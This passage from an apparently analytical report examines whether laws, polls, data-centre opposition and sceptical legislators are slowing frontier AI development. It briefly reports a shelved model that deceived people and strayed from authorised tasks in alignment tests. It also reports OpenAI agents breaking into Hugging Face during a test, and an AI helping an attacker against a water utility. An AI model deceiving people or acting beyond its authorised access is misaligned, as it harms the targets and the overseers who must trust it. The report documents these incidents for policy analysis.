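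The audits may still be useful. Amodei says the Accord recommended steps similar to working with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to do. The audits could also lead to binding rules, since the signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. And a company that ignored an auditor's written warning would find it harder to defend itself in court.

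### Products that arrived late

The best evidence that regulation causes delays comes from products that companies released elsewhere first, because the delay can be counted in days from the first release.

| Product | First public release | Release in the EU | Gap | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
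| Image-reading versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Withheld | – | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | Not specified |

Italy's data protection authority also got ChatGPT taken offline there for four weeks in the spring of 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data.

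None of these delays came from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. The laws at issue protect personal data or stop large platforms from shutting out competitors, and neither aim has much to do with catastrophic risk. A company may also blame a law for a delay that has other causes, such as translation or a shortage of chips. Apple was disputing competition rules with the Commission and had an interest in showing Europeans that those rules had drawbacks for them. OpenAI released Sora in the UK on the same late date as in the EU, although the UK is not subject to the EU's AI and competition laws.

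More importantly, the gaps measure how long Europeans waited, and the companies continued their research in the meantime. While Meta AI was unavailable in Europe, Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and trained their successors. Losing a market can slow research by reducing the revenue that funds it, but a few months without European users would have made little difference to companies that were raising or earning tens of billions of dollars.

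China has gone further than Europe in requiring official checks before release. Under its Interim Measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu may have needed some of those five and a half months to improve the product.

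The assessment mostly covers political content, illegal material and the treatment of personal data. A model that is good at hacking could still pass, while a harmless one could fail for discussing forbidden subjects. The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. China can use them to delay a model's release, but it has not used them to limit the training or internal use of stronger models.

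### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

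OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, no more than seven weeks after the planned release of the model it replaced. OpenAI reported that the replacement scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The decision therefore seems to have kept a worse-behaved model from customers without making its replacement much better behaved than GPT-6 Astra. Shelving a model was still a sacrifice in a close race, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But a company can still use a shelved model internally, so outsiders can infer little from the decision about the speed of OpenAI's research.

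Anthropic's delays go further because some of them apply to research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the steps that Amodei announced on 30 November:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it at once.
- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had caused this and that the delay could grow.
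- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if rivals pulled ahead.

The 14-day wait is the weakest. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, its capability researchers could still use the newest one for about 11 of every 13 weeks, and the previous one for the other two. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

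Postponing the training run sets a developer back more. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a two-month lead would lose most of it by waiting six weeks. But it may recover some of that time. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for a frontier developer, it will have about 17% more compute after six weeks. A run that would have taken three months could then finish about two weeks faster, leaving a net delay of about four weeks.

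Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that shareholders expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay. They may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or that it was a good way to win over customers and legislators.

Amodei hopes that other companies will follow. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and the companies then take more interest in those practices. Embedded evaluators offer some support for this, since White reports that Altman promised soon after Amodei's September essay to use them too. But evaluators do little to slow a company down. A delay is harder to copy, because a rival gains most by continuing while Anthropic waits.

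These choices are also hard to separate completely from the law. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its published safety standards, and both companies acted while the Commission was questioning them or about to. OpenAI also faced public anger over the Hugging Face break-in. But neither company is known to have said that a legal duty forced it to wait, and no law in force would have required a 14-day wait or a postponed training run.

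### Has the frontier slowed?

If the rules had slowed development much, the best models should be improving more slowly than before. The research group Epoch AI tracks their progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored a record 174, five points more than the previous best model, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch found that this score beat the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

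The scores are rising at least as fast as before, so there is no visible slowdown. If a rule had halved the speed of frontier AI development, the change would be hard to miss in these figures, unless something else had doubled the speed at the same time. The trend is evidence against the view that existing laws have already brought AI development under control.

But the index can't show that the rules have had no effect, because nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have moved without the rules. If AI's growing role in AI research would have raised progress to 18 points a year, and rules and caution took away 4, the index would still show 14. This is a realistic possibility, given Amodei's belief that self-improvement has sped up progress drastically since the summer of 2026.

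Small delays would also be hard to detect in the index, even if every developer had released its latest model a month late. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 1.6 points in six weeks and by 1.2 in the 30 days of a government review. But it rises in jumps when a company releases a model, and the November jump alone equalled about four months of the trend.

Most of the trend also predates the rules. In the 26 months between September 2024 and the November record, SB 53 was in force for only the last ten months, and the Commission could fine developers of frontier models for only the last three. The Accord was six weeks old by then. Planning and training a model takes many months, so rules from the second half of 2026 may not affect models until 2027.

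Finally, the index covers models that outsiders can test, while the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. A law that delayed every release by six months would lower the index even if companies used their unreleased models to speed up research. A limit on research might not affect the index until the companies had run out of finished models to release. For tracking recursive self-improvement, the dates when a company starts training a model and when its researchers first use it are more useful than its release date.

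Those dates are rarely public. Outsiders can measure the delay to Anthropic's postponed run only because Amodei announced both the original month and the new one, and the delay to OpenAI's shelved model only because its planned release date became known. A regulator could measure delays that can't be detected from benchmarks by collecting planned and actual dates from every frontier developer, in confidence if necessary. It would have to collect the plans before any rule took effect, because a company that knew it would be judged by its delays could claim to have planned to go faster.

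## Does public distrust slow AI development?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in 2026 it became an election issue. But opinion can slow AI only if people act on it. They could refuse to use AI, oppose data centres near their homes, elect politicians who restrict AI, or withhold funding. By December 2026 local opponents had stopped or delayed many data centres, but more people were using AI and the largest technology companies were spending more on it.

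### Worry, rules and speed

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with different questions about AI and randomly selected respondents. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, for instance, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

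In 2021, Americans who were concerned about AI outnumbered those who were excited by only about two to one. The concerned share reached 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, but feelings have become stronger. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup found that attitudes became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 38% were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

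Americans worry about AI more than most people do. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea.

Regulation is more popular still. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a polling group close to the Democratic Party, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up from 60% in December 2025. Only 12% wanted less, and most Republicans and most frequent AI users wanted more. "More regulation" could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on superintelligence, but in a Rutgers poll, 59% chose strict regulation over minimal regulation to promote innovation.

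The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had put the share who thought it was too quick at 63% in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults found growing worry about the pace.

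Somewhat fewer people say they want a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Asked to choose, 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents put safe and responsible development above keeping the American lead, and 23% put the lead first. These questions didn't mention the possible downsides of a slowdown, such as delayed medical treatments, so support might fall if people had to weigh them.

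AI also matters less to voters than these majorities suggest. Navigator Research asked people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October 2026. No other issue's share rose as much, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare.

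One reason may be that most people expect AI to change their lives fairly slowly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) compared the views of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

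Anthropic's employees see its newest models first, but their forecasts may not be better, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. Either way, a worker who expects to keep most of their tasks until 2030 has little reason to demand a limit on AI research by next spring.

### People who distrust AI still use it

A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Yet 48% used it at least monthly, up six points from June. In an Ipsos poll reported in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of adults said AI products made them nervous, and the same share expected to use AI more in future.

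Many people who worry about AI also use it. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans. Bad experiences don't seem to stop many people from using AI either. More Americans got news from chatbots in 2026 than in 2025, although 57% of those who do so come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*).

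People who distrust AI can still have reasons to use it. Someone who gives up a useful chatbot loses its help, while the developer loses perhaps $20 a month and carries on. That person is in much the same position as a company that slows down alone. Many people also use AI because an employer or teacher expects it. A boycott by users who pay nothing would free up chips that the company could use for research.

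Distrust may still keep demand lower than it would otherwise be, and a developer with fewer paying customers has less money for its next model. But use has grown, so distrust has not been strong enough to shrink the market.

### Neighbours against data centres

People can do more to stop a data centre than to stop a chatbot, because a local council or planning board usually has to approve the building. Residents object to the noise, the use of water and land, and the effect on their electricity bills, so most don't need an opinion about superintelligence to oppose a data centre.

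Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. The news site Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. By February 2026 legislators in at least six states had proposed moratoriums on new data centres, with New York's to last at least three years.

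These sums look large even compared with the $650 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But a project's announced value covers several years of spending, and a delayed project may go ahead later or move to a county with less opposition. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the first $64 billion outright, less than 3% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. They have probably blocked more since then, given how prominent data centres became in the 2026 elections.

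Losing a data centre sets a developer back less than one might expect, because compute is growing fast. The table uses Gan's assumptions that compute would otherwise double every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Compute permanently lost | How late the developer reaches any given amount of compute | Research speed if every activity loses the same share |
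|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 95% |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 87% |
| 50% | 6 months | 71% |

Opposition would matter more if it slowed the growth of compute. If a developer's compute doubled every seven months instead of every six, the developer would reach its two-year target four months late, and the delay would grow every year. Moratoriums in many states might slow growth this much if companies couldn't build in other states or abroad.

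### What the 2026 midterms showed

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres were prominent in major races before the midterms. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. According to Parekh, who writes about the AI business, governors who had campaigned for tougher data-centre rules won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Candidates can therefore win on such a platform even in states with many data centres and when AI companies and their investors spend heavily on a campaign.

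It is harder to show that AI decided any of these races. A month before the vote, people chose the cost of living as a priority nearly three times as often as AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

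Many people also blame data centres for higher electricity bills, which made them partly a cost-of-living issue. A governor can answer that complaint by making data centres pay for their own power lines and generators. This rule makes each site more expensive, but it could speed up construction because neighbours would have less to object to.

State officials can influence where companies build and on what terms, and the California bills would go much further. Congress could limit research across the country, but a federal law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, though 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. Parekh says that after the election, data centre construction "bends, it doesn't break".

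### Investors who doubt the returns

Investors may distrust AI in a narrower sense, by doubting that it will earn back what it costs. If they stopped funding it, development would slow across the industry, even without a law requiring it.

Investors have had such doubts several times. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. In November 2025 Bank of America's survey of fund managers found, for the first time in about 20 years, that more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little. Yet the four technology companies planned to spend well over 50% more in 2026 than the roughly $400 billion they spent in 2025.

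Competition explains much of this. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. A company can find other uses for surplus data centres, but it may lose its place in the market if it builds too few. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can also pay for most of their construction from the profits of older businesses, so doubtful shareholders have little influence over them.

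Developers without such profits are more vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. OpenAI has to keep raising money from outsiders, so a collapse in confidence could cut its spending within months. That would slow development, but nobody could choose the timing, and it would reduce safety research as well as other work. So far, investors' doubts have affected share prices much more than spending.

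### Distrust that rewards good regulators

Distrust might also slow dangerous work indirectly, by giving regulators and developers a reason to behave well. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens, using a model of three groups whose members copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff. Users adopt AI or avoid it. Developers work safely, at some cost, or unsafely. Regulators receive funding only when people use AI, and they either enforce the rules, also at a cost, or fail to.

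In the basic version, users can't tell a good regulator from a bad one. Regulators therefore get the same funding whether or not they enforce anything, so they always do better by not spending money on enforcement. Without enforcement, working safely costs developers money and gains them nothing, so they don't do it. Users then adopt the AI only if an unsafe product is better for them than none.

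The outcome can change if users know the regulators' record and adopt AI only when the regulators do their job. In one of the paper's simulations, a regulator's funding is worth 4, enforcement costs 0.5, safe work costs 0.5, and an enforcing regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on a developer that cuts corners. The table shows what regulators gain by enforcing and what developers gain by working safely, if other developers work safely.

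| Type of user | Regulator's gain from enforcing | Developer's gain from safe work if the regulator enforces | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses AI | −0.5 | 1 | Regulators stop enforcing and developers cut corners |
| Never uses AI | −0.5 | −0.5 | Nobody enforces the rules or works safely |
| Uses AI only if regulators enforce | 3.5 | 1 | Regulators enforce and developers work safely |
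| Uses AI only if regulators enforce, but enforcement costs 5 | −1 | 1 | Regulators give up and users stay away |

In the second row, people distrust AI whatever anyone does. A careful developer then spends money on safety without winning any customers, and an honest regulator gains nothing from its honesty. If campaigners persuade people that all AI companies are equally reckless and control every regulator, they remove one of the few rewards for developing AI carefully or regulating it honestly.

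Governments could instead pay regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. In the model, this helps only for a while. Once developers act safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and developers go back to acting unsafely.

The model assumes that anyone who distrusts AI refuses to use it, so its second row doesn't describe actual users very well. A worried person who uses a chatbot every day has the same effect as an enthusiast in the first row. The surveys therefore give little reason to hope that distrust is already restraining developers through market pressure.

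Alalawi and colleagues' model, like Han and colleagues' model of the race, counts harm to users but not to bystanders. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model also doesn't fully capture the race between companies. And a tax-funded regulator would keep its funding even if nobody used AI, though voters could still punish the politicians who oversee it.

People need to know which regulators do their job. They had no way to judge the White House's voluntary reviews while the framework for them was secret. People do seem to want independent checks. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 21% included AI companies. But good checks are expensive because testing a frontier model takes skilled staff and a lot of compute. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own testing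 capacity and subsidise organisations that do the work well, which would move regulators from the last row of the table towards the third.

### Will strict rules come by default?

Some people expect strict regulation to arrive without much campaigning. They argue that most people don't want AI to upend their lives and will demand rules once they see that it might. They also expect AI to improve over several years in public view, and they think governments can control it because it depends on chips from a few manufacturers. They conclude that campaigners should worry more about the quality of the rules than about whether there will be any, since a bad law may be hard to replace.

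The prediction about public demand has held up well. Two thirds of Americans want more regulation, and the share who call AI a priority tripled in ten months. If that share kept rising by five points a month, as it did between August and October 2026, it would match healthcare's 41% in February 2027. However, two months of growth after a series of alarming incidents are a weak basis for a forecast.

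Public distrust has not led to strict rules so far. When New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, 60% of Americans already wanted more regulation. A legislator can satisfy a general wish for regulation with a transparency law, and few voters will know how it differs from a stricter one.

The public doesn't see all of AI's progress, and recursive self-improvement would happen mostly inside companies' own data centres. Laws also take time. SB 27's limits would start at least nine months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. That would be quick for a legislature, but it already falls within the period in which Amodei fears a much worse incident.

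Even if AI disrupts daily life first, people may demand rules that have little to do with catastrophe. When Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of all respondents shared it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A law that required a human driver in every truck would protect his job, but an AI company could comply with it and still automate all of its research.

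Worries about safety may be catching up with other worries about AI. In October 2026, 44% of Navigator Research's respondents put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, ahead of the economy at 35%. That category included everything from scams and cyberattacks to AI threatening humanity, so it is unclear how many of them were thinking of catastrophe. But about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A party that wanted to limit research on AI self-improvement could appeal to that view. It would still have to explain why the limit should apply to research that voters never see, and the default argument gives no reason to expect anyone to do so in time.

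### Which work gets delayed

When a developer loses compute or money, its managers decide what to cut. Gan's baseline company uses 45 of its 100 units of compute for customers and 5 for safety research. If opposition to data centres reduced its compute by 10 units, it could take all 10 from customers, who would lose 22% of their service, while capability research continued at full speed. It could instead stop safety research and take only 5 units from customers.

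Blocking data centres may therefore make useful products scarcer and more expensive without slowing the dangerous work much. A race encourages a company to neglect its customers, but it can't do so for long, because they pay for the research. Under the compute floors that Lifland and colleagues propose, a shortage of data centres would slow capability research too.

Very large sites are a partial exception. The biggest training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and another location for a site that large is hard to find quickly. Refusing permission for one could therefore delay a particular model. Developers can spread training over several smaller sites, though this is more complicated and may be slower.

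A boycott would affect products even more directly, starting with the ones people can most easily do without. Distrust would have a better chance of slowing dangerous work if it made company leaders more cautious about research. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and disclosed the pause on 30 November. Outsiders can't tell how much of the pause was due to public anger over the Hugging Face break-in and how much to GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results in alignment tests.

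## What happens when lawmakers doubt the danger?

Voters who want AI to slow down need legislators who think a slowdown would prevent harm. A legislator who thinks the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated will see a delay as a loss of medicines and income with no benefit.

Suppose a year's delay would do society 1 unit of harm and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do 100 units. If that chance is 10%, the delay prevents an average of 5 units of harm and is clearly worthwhile. If it is 1%, the delay prevents only half a unit, which is less than it causes. Doubtful legislators may also want stronger proof before they restrict anyone. A legislator who puts the chance at 10%, but won't act until a catastrophe seems more likely than not, rejects a delay that would prevent five times as much harm as it causes. Better evidence might persuade a legislator who puts the chance at 1%, but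 the one who puts it at 10% disagrees about how much proof a restriction needs.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a thorough case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Companies can improve AI models quickly, but a better model affects the economy only after somebody builds a product from it and people reorganise their work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

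AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such failures, and regulators' efforts to prevent them, will keep adoption slow in medicine and other risky fields.

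If AI does harm mainly when people use it, slowing research prevents little of that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI, whether an accident, a criminal or a misaligned model causes it. A case reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) supports this approach. An AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. But the Senate witness who described the case added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

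The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to keep becoming more automated, but gradually. They also expect a reckless system to fail in unimportant settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but they broke into another company while doing so. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the senators that about 700 of the 10,000 agents took part.

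Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Observing the asteroid did not make an impact more likely, but AI developers learn about dangerous models partly by building them, so waiting for proof can add to the danger.

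People who reject the comparison with older technologies may also oppose a slowdown. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can spread gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. Yet it concludes that Western countries must not slow their defensive capabilities while their adversaries speed up.

### How much proof should a restriction need?

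In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They mainly have in mind rules that stop a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it.

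California's SB 27 would be precautionary, but it would restrict the companies whose own models might get out of control, and legislators would have to pass it. By Kapoor and Narayanan's tests, it therefore needs less justification than an emergency order blocking a model's release.

They also argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But reasonable people can also reject a company's belief that its research is safe enough to continue, and they share the risk if the company is wrong. Somebody acts on a disputed belief either way, and the principle doesn't determine whose belief should prevail.

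They object on practical grounds that restrictions gain little time, since other developers can match the best models within months. They would use those months to strengthen defences, and they accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare. Slowing development and building resilience can therefore work together. The essay also explains that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. If a government needs years to protect its hospitals and power grids, it has more reason to want AI to develop slowly.

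Doubters of this kind would still support a good deal of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what the two expect.

### Doubting the people who warn

When Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon build its own successors, several critics questioned its evidence or its sincerity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. He thought that building AI able to do everything people do would require new ideas. But he said Anthropic's argument for slowing down deserved consideration.

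Marcus's description was more accurate in June than it is now, because by August AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. That is still far from an AI designing its successor alone.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. He also told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Others suspect that AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Such motives are a good reason to check a company's figures, though the figures could still be correct.

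The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whose reply Willison (2026) reproduced, proposed a test of sincerity. The company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Rivals could then use that model to build a better one, so the frontier could keep advancing, contrary to Howard's claim that it would stand still by definition. The proposal would narrow the leader's advantage, which was closer to Howard's aim, since he opposes slowing self-improvement and wants to make it available to everyone. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies a much milder version of the restriction to Anthropic alone.

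### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies could also use scepticism about superintelligence to fend off regulation. Tobacco companies had done this since the 1950s by insisting that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with climate change. Both industries only had to persuade the public and officials that the question was still open, not prove that their products were safe.

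Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI. The people who understand the technology best are often building it, as if tobacco growers had been the main experts on cancer. Climate scientists can measure warming and explain it with basic physics, but nobody can study a superintelligence before one exists. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

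By the autumn of 2026, however, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for limits while the president dismissed the danger. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Trump compared fears of AI taking over to warnings about climate change. Baum had foreseen that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental concern. That motive could explain a vague promise, but it doesn't explain well why Amodei asked for the government to be able to block risky training.

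The comparison with tobacco also fails because AI companies have no settled science to deny. Experts who take the subject seriously disagree widely, and many doubters are academics with nothing to gain from weak regulation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wide range of forecasts, made by a panel in April and May, for when AI would outperform 90% of professionals at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If so, that expert expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would arrive by 2039 and the same chance that it would arrive after 2065. The superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

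AI could automate AI research long before it outperforms lawyers, managers and accountants at a reasonable price, so lawmakers can't infer from these dates that self-improvement is decades away.

The institute's next survey asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 1% if progress was slow until 2030 and 5% if it was rapid. In the example at the start of this section, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. A legislator could therefore sensibly oppose the delay if they expected slow progress and support it if they expected rapid progress, so doubt about how fast AI will improve can matter as much as doubt about whether it is dangerous.

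### Did the incidents change minds?

The forecasters answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. If such evidence could settle the argument, policymakers' positions should have changed in the following months.

| Policymaker | Before the break-in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI | Pressed for a vote on it and proposed liability for hacking by AI agents |
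| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | Championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Negotiated a federal safety bill |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson, Republican | Supported the same ban | Warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" |
| President Donald Trump | Revoked Biden's reporting requirements | Called the danger a hoax, then signed a voluntary accord |
| European Commission | Proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the Act |

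Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the two senators had introduced their testing bill in 2025, so the incidents strengthened a position they already held. Hawley's later bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents both criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his own party.

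Cruz appears to have changed his position the most. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove his ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Fourteen months later he was negotiating safety rules with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the talks largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, so the break-in may not have been the main cause. The draft also let Cruz pursue his earlier aim, because it would override state AI laws.

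Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill stalled within three weeks. On 10 September the negotiators hoped to introduce their bill within about a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September Everett and Gold could not say whether a bill would appear before the election (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

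Some of the remaining opposition came from concern about competition rather than doubt about the danger. At the hearing that Liu describes, the Republican Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but said China would not join a pause. The Democrat Gary Peters had a similar worry. More evidence that AI is dangerous won't by itself persuade senators who fear that a rival would carry on.

Trump's position is less consistent than his posts suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June his administration had suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A government can therefore reject the idea of an AI takeover and still restrict AI for national security reasons. But restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily slow the research behind the next one.

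There is little evidence that European officials have changed their minds about the danger. In November 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, presented the proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Eleven months later the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but under separate rules for general-purpose models that legislators had adopted in 2024. Officials were enforcing an existing law, and might have done so whatever they believed about the risk of catastrophe.

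### Warnings that did not come true

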